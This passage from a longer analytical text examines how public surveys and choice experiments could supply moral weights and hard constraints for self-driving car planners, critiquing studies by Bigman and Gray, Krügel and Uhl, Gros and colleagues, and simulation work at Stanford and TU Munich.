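Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, make a similar point about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If it had forced people to choose between black and white victims, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted to share the road with cars that acted on it.

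### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray tested how much leaving out the option of equal treatment affected people's answers. They recruited samples designed to resemble the US and British populations, and kept 2,352 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. One group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally.

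When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants chose to save women. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. The forced group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's overall pattern, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the difference. The 87.7% measures how many people leaned towards saving women, but not how strongly they felt.

In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. 89.9% of participants chose the first. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because the question was about what information a car may use.

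In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues on the Moral Machine team objected to the wording because "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. An option to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately would describe the same policy but attract fewer people. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke the law. Awad and colleagues observed that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

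Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after finishing their dilemmas, could adjust a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Users most often chose equality for sex and fitness, but they still favoured the young over the old. Only status showed a clear reversal. Users had tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. The team conceded that the dilemmas had not let people explicitly ask for equality.

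The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests. Each started at a position estimated from the user's own dilemma choices, so anyone who left it alone appeared to confirm those choices. The midpoint also had no label. Awad and colleagues partly addressed the problem with the starting positions by looking separately at people who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern.

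Despite their dispute, both teams found that people given the option of treating everyone equally regardless of sex, fitness or status usually chose it. The teams disagree about age, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment when asked with the original wording. Both methods would therefore support a ban on using sex, fitness or status, but only one would support a ban on using age.

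Age may be harder because people have different reasons for favouring a child. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years, and perceived vulnerability. A rule could exclude the years a person has left and still give extra protection to the vulnerable, including a frail 80-year-old. An experiment that shows only a child and an elderly person cannot separate these reasons.

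People have also supported a rule about what the car does rather than whom it saves. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even where another action would have produced more well-being. A planner could follow this rule without classifying anyone. But a default allows exceptions, so it would be wrong to implement this preference as "never swerve".

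### Distributing risk instead of deaths

In the German survey described earlier, Krügel and Uhl asked people to position a self-driving car between two other road users rather than choose victims. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car in 99 steps. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and took part. The sample matched the German population on age, gender and region, but it represents only people who understood the task.

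For an empty self-driving car between two occupied ones, the researchers fitted this line:

distance from the fuller car = 50.14 + 2.17r

The distance is in steps, with the middle at about 50, and r is the number of people in the fuller car divided by the number in the other. When r is 5, the line gives a distance of about 61, so participants on average moved the car about 11 steps towards the lone occupant. When they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, the same calculation gives about 58.

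Moving away from the middle increased the passenger's own risk, because the middle minimised the total chance of a collision. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they understood this, and 99 of 108 identified the middle as safest. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, so the social dilemma may be milder in everyday traffic.

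The comparison with Bonnefon and colleagues is not quite fair. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive, which resembles the moral question in the earlier surveys, and people answered that altruistically too. The conflict in those surveys appeared when people said what they would buy. Nobody in the German survey had to buy anything, and Krügel and Uhl suggest an experiment in which participants lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

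If passengers really would accept slightly more risk, other road users could be considerably safer. In simulations reported in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that took everyone's risk into account slightly increased the risk to its own vehicle and significantly reduced the risk to other road users.

The German results also help to interpret Reed's red line that vehicles should protect all road users equally. In this survey, the middle position gives both neighbours equal space and an equal chance of dying. Participants moved away from the middle, so on average they did not want equal protection in either sense. Their choices fit better with giving every life equal weight.

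Equal weight can lead to very unequal risks. Suppose the self-driving car is empty, every collision kills everyone in the car it hits, and the chance of a collision rises exponentially as the gap narrows, at the same rate on both sides. If the neighbouring cars hold n₁ and n₂ people and the chances of hitting them are p₁ and p₂, expected deaths are lowest where:

n₁p₁ = n₂p₂

When one car carries five people and the other only a driver, the lone driver's chance of dying is five times that of each person in the fuller car. If the lone driver faces a bus carrying 50 people instead, it is 50 times. The survey included no more than five people in a car, so it cannot show whether participants would have accepted a fiftyfold difference.

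Goodall explains in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) that counting all lives equally is not enough, because it ignores who benefits from a risk and can move risk onto people who never agreed to it. He suggests that the penalty for endangering someone should rise faster than the probability of their death, which would penalize concentrating danger on one person more heavily. A hard cap on each person's risk would be a blunter solution. The planner could count lives equally up to the cap, but could not keep moving towards the lone driver as the bus filled up.

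Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.088 when the car on the other side also held one person). Every collision in the survey was fatal, so a cyclist's greater fragility could not explain the extra room.

Some of the choices may have reflected a driving habit rather than a moral judgement. In an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl reported that participants moved the car less when the fuller vehicle was on the right. They suspected this was because German drivers must leave a corridor for emergency vehicles beside the far-left lane. A planner trained directly on these answers would also learn the habit.

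A larger follow-up, Krügel and Uhl's *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), suggests that the main result also holds outside Germany. It compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This similarity contrasts with the Moral Machine's clusters of countries, although the Moral Machine covered 130 countries and used different tasks.

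Agreement of this kind supports a shared set of weights better than a shared prohibition. In the German survey, at least, participants chose the best position for the car but could not mark any position as unacceptable. Someone who placed the car at 61 might have tolerated 80 or found 62 unacceptable. Researchers would have to ask participants directly how much risk a car may impose on one person to find that limit.

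### Drawings, animations and a fixed rule

The way a scene looks can change what people consider important. Gros and colleagues compared black-and-white schematic drawings with colour 3D animations of traffic scenes. Participants acted as observers and judged which attributes should matter to the car's decision. With animations, they gave higher priority to physical damage and vulnerability and lower priority to preserving the car. They also agreed more about whether the list was complete, although a larger share suggested additions.

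In her thesis, which covers experiments with text, images and 3D video, Gros similarly reports that more immersive formats encouraged people to reason about outcomes. People's priorities also shifted between traffic situations.

Gros and colleagues describe the effect of the animations as greater utilitarianism, but the ratings do not quite establish that. Someone who thinks a car must never risk an injury to save time would also rate physical damage as highly relevant, so the ratings cannot distinguish people who give injury a lot of weight from people who treat avoiding it as an absolute rule. The researchers also define perceived vulnerability separately from physical harm, so giving it more priority is not simply a way to reduce injuries.

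The animations differed from the drawings in movement, colour, depth and background detail, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Gros and colleagues suspect that the animations had a stronger emotional effect. They caution that strong emotion can also bias judgement, so the more realistic format is not necessarily better. An animation makes an injury vivid but does little to show that an action is illegal, whereas a written description can emphasise both equally.

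A modest shift of this kind may change a goal function only slightly. If animations raised the weight on injury by 10%, the car would choose differently in some close cases. The effect on a hard constraint can be larger, because the constraint is either in the software or not. Suppose a regulator adopted every prohibition that at least 80% of people supported. If a change of format moved support from 85% to 75%, the regulator would drop the prohibition, and the car could then do something that its software had previously ruled out regardless of the consequences.

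A cautious regulator could test each proposed ban in several wordings and formats, and adopt only those with broad support in the least favourable version. Bans on considering sex, fitness and status would pass an 80% threshold even in Bigman and Gray's less favourable wording. A ban on considering who broke the law would fail, because a small majority wanted the car to consider it. The bans that passed would still need testing with animations, which may make a victim's frailty much harder to ignore than a sentence does.

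## Choice experiments that estimate moral weights

A planner that adds up penalties needs a weight for each attribute. The weights determine, for example, how serious a traffic offence the car may commit to prevent a broken arm. Researchers can estimate them with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in the same few attributes. The theory behind the method is decades old, and *Models of Moral Decision Making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) lists transport, health, marketing and political science among the fields that use it. In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published an ethical goal function for automated vehicles with weights estimated by this method.

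### From choices to weights

The usual model assumes that a person gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its attributes:

V(A) = Σₖ βₖxₖ(A)

Here xₖ(A) is the level of attribute k in option A, and βₖ is its weight. The model adds random noise to each score, to stand for everything the researchers did not measure, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability of picking A is:

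P(A) = exp(V(A)) / Σⱼ exp(V(j))

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. This is the multinomial logit model. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives the better option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%.

Researchers can see people's choices but not the scores behind them, so they use software to search for the weights that would have made the recorded choices most probable. Suppose two manoeuvres differ only in that one crosses a solid line, and 75 of 100 people pick the legal one. The best-fitting weight on crossing the line is then −ln(75/25), or −1.10. If 99 people pick the legal one, the weight is −4.60.

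If all 100 pick it, no finite weight fits best, because a larger weight always makes the answers slightly more probable. The method therefore cannot produce a numerical estimate from unanimous answers, which are the strongest support this question could give a prohibition.

The model also treats disagreement between people as noise. A weight of −1.10 could come from 100 people who each mildly dislike crossing the line and waver about it, or from 75 people who would never cross it and 25 who always would.

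### Choosing the attributes

An experiment can only produce weights for the attributes it includes. In *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the relevant attributes by surveying 100 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus. The survey used traffic scenes on 11 topics, such as disability, profession and delay. Each topic had a critical version, with a high probability of harm, and a non-critical version set in ordinary driving. In one critical scene, the brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. Participants rated how relevant each of ten attributes was to the car's decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

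| Attribute | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (years already lived) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Random choice | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
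| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Legality and damage to the car mattered more in ordinary driving, while physical and psychological harm mattered more when lives were at stake. Gros and colleagues concluded that a goal function may need different weights for the two kinds of situation. About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes damage to property and animals.

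When several scenes involved the same attribute, the researchers used its highest average rating, because they wanted to know whether it was *ever* relevant. This gives attributes with more scenes more chances to score high. Social utility still ranked last, even though it had scenes about profession, gender and family, so the participants' dislike of it seems reliable.

Relevance ratings cannot serve as weights, and like the ratings of drawings and animations, they do not distinguish absolute rules from strong preferences. A high rating for fair innings does not even show whom the car should favour. The researchers left legislators to decide whether to include each attribute, and noted that their sample of students and university staff might be biased.

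For the later experiment, Gros and colleagues kept physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings and legality, which they say had consistently ranked as most relevant in their previous experiments, and added environmental harm. The ratings in the table do not fully support this ranking, because vulnerability scored higher than moral responsibility, fair innings and legality in both kinds of scene. Leaving vulnerability out of the later experiment matters to anyone who thinks a car should take extra care around a frail pedestrian.

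The resulting goal function also has no weight for delay, although Gros and colleagues had regarded arrival time as the car's goal, to be traded off against safety. The function therefore cannot determine how long a car should stay behind a cyclist, and it does not test Reed's red line against taking risks to save time.

### A fixed rule, then weights

The December experiment had 89 participants, and the researchers kept 87 after checking for inattentive answers. Most were students (78%) and aged 18 to 24 (80%). Only 8% travelled mainly by car, compared with 36% by bicycle, so drivers had little influence on the weights.

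Each attribute had four levels. Legality ranged from full compliance to running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road, with briefly entering a bus lane and speeding by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area in between. In every example of lawbreaking, the car was avoiding an unexpected obstacle, so the answers apply to emergencies rather than impatient driving.

Software generated 30 choice sets, 12 critical and 18 non-critical, and each participant saw a random 24 of them. Each set described two actions in words and offered a third option, in which the car took no action. Participants chose the third option only 3.4% of the time. The researchers treated this choice as a refusal of both actions, but a participant could also have read it as letting the car carry on, with unknown results. The 3.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people objected to the trade-off itself.

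The goal function works in two stages. It first sorts physical harm into a low group (no harm or a minor injury) and a high group (a severe injury or death):

if harm group(A) < harm group(B), choose A

if harm group(B) < harm group(A), choose B

if the groups are the same, choose the option with the higher weighted score

The weighted score uses one set of weights for the low group and another for the high group. The first rule is a lexical priority with two levels. A car that followed that rule would run a red light, wreck the surroundings and leave a child with lasting trauma and a small fracture to spare a careless 80-year-old a disabling injury.

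Some people would accept that result, but the main data cannot show how many. In all 30 choice sets, both actions belonged to the same harm group, so no participant faced a choice that the fixed rule would settle. Gros and colleagues kept the groups apart because they expected people to avoid severe harm regardless of the other attributes, and such choices would have revealed little about those attributes. They took the rule from a pilot study in which physical harm consistently dominated. The pilot they describe had ten participants and also tested the wording of the scenes.

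They later say the results validate the two-part structure. The results give some support to using separate weights for the two kinds of scene, but the only part of the function that works like a prohibition is based on the pilot and on an assumption built into the design.

The rule puts death and severe injury in the same group, so it does not prioritize avoiding a death over avoiding a severe injury. The priority between them depends on the weights.

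### An older person's death against a younger person's injury

These are the estimated weights for critical scenes. The option with the highest total wins.

| Attribute | Weight of each level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury 0.45, death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | Full 0, partial −1.40, none −1.89, pushed into the road −1.47 |
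| Age of the person harmed | Over 80: 0, 50 to 70: −0.33, 20 to 49: −1.77, child: −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal 0, minor offence −1.71, moderate −1.24, severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0, low 0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

Only the gap of 1.15 between the weights on severe injury and death is informative. Every action in these scenes led to one or the other, so adding the same number to both weights would change every action's score equally and leave the choices the same. Weights of 0 for severe injury and −1.15 for death would therefore predict the same choices. The positive weight on severe injury does not mean that participants wanted to injure people.

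Researchers usually avoid such signs by fixing one level of each attribute at zero. One of the constants in a logit model, which capture any general tendency to pick a particular option, also has to be zero (*Mixture Models*, lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL). Gros and colleagues say they used the first level of each attribute as a baseline. However, their model for critical scenes has 23 parameters, which equals the 20 levels in the table plus three constants, so they seem to have estimated the baseline levels too.

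Now suppose the car must either kill a person over 80 or severely injure someone aged 20 to 49, and everything else is equal.

| Outcome | Physical harm | Age | Total | Total without age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person over 80 dies | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| A person aged 20 to 49 is severely injured | 0.45 | −1.77 | −1.32 | 0.45 |

The death has the higher total, so the car kills the older person to spare the younger one an injury. If a regulator excludes age, as the German ethics commission's rule would require, the injury totals 0.45 and the death −0.70, so the car injures the younger person instead.

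The goal function also overstates how firm the preference is. By the logit formula, a lead of 0.62 means about 65% of participants would choose the death. A planner picks the option with the highest score, so the car would always make a choice that about a third of participants would reject.

This example shows how the function works but is weak evidence about what the public wants. The weight of −1.77 has a standard error of 0.63, and the result would reverse if the true weight were closer to zero than −1.15, about one standard error away. Deleting a column from the table is also only a rough way to apply a ban on age. A proper test would require re-estimating the whole model without age, because the other weights would shift and might pick up part of age's effect.

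Other comparisons in the table imply that, all else being equal, a car with these weights would speed through a residential area rather than briefly enter a bus lane, and would hit a child rather than a 30-year-old. These strange rankings are probably noise, since the errors on the weights are large, but a planner would act on them unless someone noticed and corrected them.

A simple sum may also misrepresent what participants meant. Some explained that moral responsibility matters less when the person at fault is a child, but the function gives full responsibility the same weight at every age. If a car using this function had to hit either a child who ran out without looking (0 − 1.30 = −1.30) or an 80-year-old on a crossing (−1.89 + 0 = −1.89), with the same injury either way, it would hit the child. Researchers could add a separate weight for children who are at fault, and Gros and colleagues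 suggest testing such interactions in future work.

### How well one function fits 87 people

The researchers tested their model by fitting it to four-fifths of the answers and using it to predict the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every answer once. The model predicted correctly 63.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five rounds.

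That accuracy figure comes from reduced models, not from the full models whose weights appear in the table above. In the full models, 13 pairs of weights for critical scenes and 30 pairs for non-critical ones had correlations above 0.8, so the data could hardly distinguish the weights in each pair. The researchers therefore dropped or merged parameters until about 14 remained in each model, and then measured accuracy.

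A low score could mean that the function is poor or that people disagree, since no single function can predict both sides of a disagreement. Participants did disagree a good deal. Gros and colleagues calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, on a scale where 1 means everyone gives the same answers and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Researchers who use the measure usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

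If people split 77 to 23 on every choice, alpha would be about 0.29, ignoring the few who picked neither action. Even the best single function would then predict only about 77% of the answers. The 63.8% accuracy therefore probably reflects both disagreement between people and weights that miss some of the majority's preferences.

Gros and colleagues see the disagreement as an ordinary part of ethics that democracies routinely handle. They present the function as the central tendency of a group of students and as a demonstration that the method is feasible. That description is fair, but it offers only limited evidence of society's preferences. Some of the variation may also come from individuals answering inconsistently. Although 74% of participants felt somewhat or very confident in their decisions, some admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scene again.

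### What "always" and "never" referred to

After the choices, participants said which attributes a vehicle should always take into account and which it should never consider.

| Attribute | Always consider | Never consider |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 100% | not reported |
| Psychological harm | 21% | not reported |
| Moral responsibility | 15% | 8% |
| Legality | 13% | 21% |
| Fair innings | 10% | 12% |
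| Environmental harm | 9% | 23% |

Another 30% said that no attribute should be excluded outright.

These answers concern which attributes the car should consider, not which acts it must avoid, so they are not hard constraints. A participant who would accept a bruise to avoid a worse outcome could still say that physical harm must always count. The 21% who chose "never" for legality wanted the car to ignore whether an action was legal, which is nearly the opposite of wanting it never to break the law.

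The answers about fair innings could support a constraint on information, such as a ban on scoring people by age. Only 12% asked for such a ban, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat young and old equally. The samples and questions differed, and the answer format may also have mattered. The reported "never" answers, including the 30% who excluded nothing, add up to 94%, so participants may have been limited to one answer each. If so, some who also objected to using age could not say so.

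Many participants expressed unease about age in their comments, yet age strongly influenced their choices. Gros and colleagues interpret this as a gap between principle and practice. It could also have arisen because participants were forced to choose, as in the Moral Machine.

### Why a finite weight always has a price

The weights for non-critical scenes can be applied to the earlier example of the car and the solid line. Avoiding a minor injury adds 1.12 points (from −0.03 to 1.09), and a severe offence such as driving on the wrong side subtracts 1.01 (from 0.02 to −0.99). If everything else is equal, the car therefore crosses the line to spare someone a small fracture. If crossing would also topple a lamp post, environmental harm rises from minimal to moderate, which subtracts another 0.20. The car then stays in its lane and someone gets hurt, because of a factor that people who say "never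 cross the line" or "never injure anyone" had not considered.

The estimated weights are also far too small to work as a prohibition. Avoiding death would have absolute priority over avoiding severe injury only if the gap between their weights exceeded the combined range of the other five attributes, which is 7.17 points in the critical table. The estimated gap is 1.15 points. Even a very large weight might no longer be enough if someone later added an attribute or extended a scale, for example from one lamp post to fifty.

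Averaging can also hide people who refuse to trade. Suppose that 30 of 100 people would never let a car cross the line to save time, and the other 70 would if the delay were long enough. As the delay in the question grows, the share who accept crossing rises and then levels off at 70%. A standard logit model with a single weight on delay has no such ceiling, so if the survey included only short delays, the model could predict that almost everyone would accept crossing to save an hour. To detect the 30 who refuse, researchers need to include delays long enough to show where acceptance stops rising.

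### Detecting a refusal to trade

Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added a penalty for such exchanges to the logit model:

V(A) = Σₖ βₖxₖ(A) + τ·I(A)

I(A) is 1 if option A worsens a sacred attribute and improves an ordinary one, and 0 otherwise. τ is negative if people dislike the exchange itself, and not only the deaths.

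One study asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 versions of a transport plan. Each version raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The estimated penalty for trading safety for time or money was −0.44, not far in size from the effect of the 20 minutes (0.57), though it narrowly missed significance on a two-sided test. Even so, 29% supported the version that saved time and money while increasing both injuries and deaths, so a sizeable minority would have opposed a rule against trading lives for time.

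The penalty is also finite. Chorus and colleagues explicitly do not assume that people who dislike a taboo trade-off will reject it, so their model measures reluctance rather than refusal. Including the penalty is still useful, because leaving it out made the weights on injuries and deaths somewhat too large and those on tax and time too small.

This distortion can be much bigger. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea in an experiment on Dutch health insurance policy with 708 people. The standard model implied that people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. Adding taboo penalties lowered that figure to €0.57, but the model then also implied that people would pay about €20 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums and led to more deaths. If a vehicle's goal function used weights from the standard model,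 people's objection to accepting deaths to save money would also affect decisions that don't save anyone money, such as whether to break a traffic rule to reduce a risk.

In a second experiment, on organ transplants with 691 people, Smeele and colleagues found no significant penalty for taboo trade-offs across the whole sample. They also divided respondents with a latent-class model, which assumes that the sample contains several hidden groups and estimates separate weights for each. In the insurance experiment, the three groups would pay about €7, €17 and €38 a month to avoid exchanging lives for lower premiums. These groups partly reflect the theory, because the researchers set the penalty to zero in any group where its estimate was significantly positive, since under the theory people cannot like taboo trade-offs.

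A latent-class model could help find people who treat a rule as absolute. In the solid-line example, it might separate the 30 who never accept crossing from the 70 who weigh it against delay. Gros and colleagues propose this kind of analysis for future work, but it needs a much larger sample than theirs, which would include about nine people with an absolute rule if one person in ten held one.

A lexicographic model assumes that a person ranks the attributes in strict priority. Researchers can check each person's answers for this pattern, for instance by looking for participants who never chose a death when the other action led to an injury. Gros and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could run this check on the 87 participants. The pattern would be weak evidence if each person had faced only a few such choices. Someone with a 76% chance of picking the injury each time, which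 the gap of 1.15 implies when all else is equal, would pick it in all of five choices about a quarter of the time, and in all of twenty choices less than once in 200 times. Another limitation, according to Chorus and colleagues, is that lexicographic models assume people refuse trade-offs in general and do not distinguish taboo trade-offs from the rest.

It may be simpler to ask people directly about their protected values, which are values they say they would not give up for any benefit. A survey could ask whether the car may cross the line towards an oncoming vehicle to save its passenger a minute, ten minutes or an hour, and then whether any saving at all would justify it. A refusal to answer can also be informative. In an experiment by McGraw and Tetlock that Chorus and colleagues describe, a relatively large share of participants refused to name a fair price for a pen once they knew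 that the seller had received it as thanks for helping a fellow student.

People give up nothing by saying "never" in a survey, though, and they can be persuaded to change their answer. In another study that Chorus and colleagues cite, Tetlock told participants about a government plan to spend less on hazardous waste cleanup, which would save 200 fewer lives. Between 35% and 72% of participants agreed with the plan, depending on how the question presented the decision. One version added only that the government had concluded the plan was morally right.

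Besides varying the wording, researchers should follow the question with a hard case. If a respondent says that no saving of time could justify crossing the line, they should ask whether the car may cross it to avoid hitting a child. If she says yes, an engineer can let the car cross the line to avoid hitting people but not to benefit the passenger. If she says no, she is putting the rule against crossing above the child's safety, and the researchers should probably check that she understood the question.

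## Simulation tests of planners with ethical constraints

A planner can apply its weights and constraints exactly and still drive in ways that the people who supplied them didn't expect. Researchers can check for this by running the planner in simulation. Gros and colleagues leave simulation to later work, so they have not yet shown how a car with their survey-based weights would drive. Other teams have built and run planners with explicit ethical terms, but they mostly chose the numbers themselves.

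### A blocked lane at Stanford

*Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early planner of this kind from Stanford University. It turns ethical considerations into costs and constraints for a car's controller, along the lines Gerdes and Thornton proposed in 2016. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) reports trials in which a real test car met an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The controller had to balance following its path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying traffic law. Thornton used virtue ethics, which focuses on an agent's character, to help justify the weight given to each aim.

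If crossing the line carries only a finite penalty, the planner must still determine how far the car should cross. The car can either cross as little as possible and pass very close to the obstacle, or cross further and leave plenty of room. Thornton told New Atlas that the close pass might be very uncomfortable for the passenger. HeraldNet's *What are the ‘ethics’ of self-driving cars?* describes something similar at a trial where sawhorses and traffic cones stood in for a road crew. The car veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones.

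Squared penalties tend to produce compromises like this. Suppose the car would have to cross the line by 1 metre to leave the crew a comfortable gap, and let y be the distance it actually crosses:

cost = a·y² + b·(1 − y)²

The first term penalises crossing and the second penalises passing too close. Their sum is lowest at y = b/(a + b). With equal weights, the car crosses by half a metre and passes half a metre too close, so it breaks the law and still frightens the crew. People who disagree about whether the car should cross might all dislike this result.

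Thornton also built a speed controller for a pedestrian crossing. It keeps updating the probability that a person at the kerb will step out and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. She developed the controller in two rounds using value sensitive design, a method for turning human values into engineering requirements and revising them after each attempt. The test car ran on a closed course.

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that an automated vehicle should break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. This matches the average answers about double white lines in Reed's survey. Taken literally, his view would also leave the car waiting behind the road crew, because it can avoid a collision by stopping.

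### Estimating who would get hurt

The Stanford trials used a few carefully arranged scenes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, tests a planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user:

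R = the highest value of p × H at any moment on the path

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 to 1. To estimate p, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely future position and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner then calculates how much of that spread the car would overlap.

The researchers estimated H by fitting a statistical curve to US crash records. It gives the probability of a serious or worse injury, based mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. There is one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no protection. For road user A, hit by B at angle α, the change in speed is:

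Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass and v is speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 13 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 35 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The formula therefore makes the planner take extra care near cyclists without anyone having to add a rule about them.

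Geisslinger and his colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of their harm model, which fits the bans on using personal information that many survey respondents wanted. The model also treats a frail 80-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old as equally easy to injure. Participants in the campus survey by Gros and colleagues rated vulnerability as fairly relevant, so some of them might object to this.

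### The cap and the four principles

The planner next sorts its paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a predicted collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It chooses from the best level that contains any path. If passing a cyclist would exceed the maximum risk and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind, however much time passing would save. When no valid path exists, the planner considers only risk, not comfort or progress.

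However, it can cap only the dangers that the planner predicts. A later version of the planner looks two seconds ahead. In the field data cited earlier, human drivers begin to overtake with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. An oncoming car at that distance would be outside the two-second window when the planner decided to pull out.

Among valid paths, the planner adds costs for progress and comfort to a cost for risk:

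J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M is based on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The invented example below gives the risks to two people in millionths. It assumes that the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and that nobody is at fault.

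| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Further out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the average and the difference have equal weights, the closer path scores 7 and the other scores 4, so the car moves farther from the cyclist. This raises the passenger's risk by 3 and lowers the cyclist's by 1, so the total risk rises from 6 to 8. Some people would call this fair, while others would see no point in making the two risks equal when doing so raises the total.

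The preprint's responsibility term, J_R, contains a mistake. It is defined as the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility, r, which is always below 1. The researchers wrote that this weighting would prevent the planner from ever trying to endanger a responsible person without any benefit. But J_R is a sum, while J_B is an average, so with two road users J_B counts only half of each person's risk. If one of them has an r of 0.6, the formula adds 0.5 of that person's risk and subtracts 0.6, so this part of the cost falls as the person's danger increases. The planner could therefore target a careless pedestrian. The later version fixes this by dividing J_R by the number of road users. The mistake did not affect the 2,000 simulations because the researchers had switched the responsibility term off.

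### Who bore the risk

Geisslinger and his colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The scenarios came from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk produced lower values than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner put its own vehicle at slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, but it put other road users at significantly less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision would hurt them more.

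This comparison is partly circular. The researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that the ethical planner was trying to minimise, so we would expect it to do well. The simulated crashes are a better test. Planners that considered risk did better there too, but the total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The results are good evidence for considering risk, but weaker evidence that sharing it fairly would reduce injuries to other people.

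### Weights from nine questions

The weights in these simulations were examples. Geisslinger and his colleagues gave every principle the same weight and published no recommended value for the maximum acceptable risk, because they wanted society to decide both by consensus.

Geisslinger later tried to derive the weights from an online public survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Each of its nine questions described two people and two ways of distributing risk between them, without mentioning traffic. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of an injury of severity 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the worst possible injury.

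| Option | Average risk | Difference in risk | Worst injury |
|---|---|---|---|
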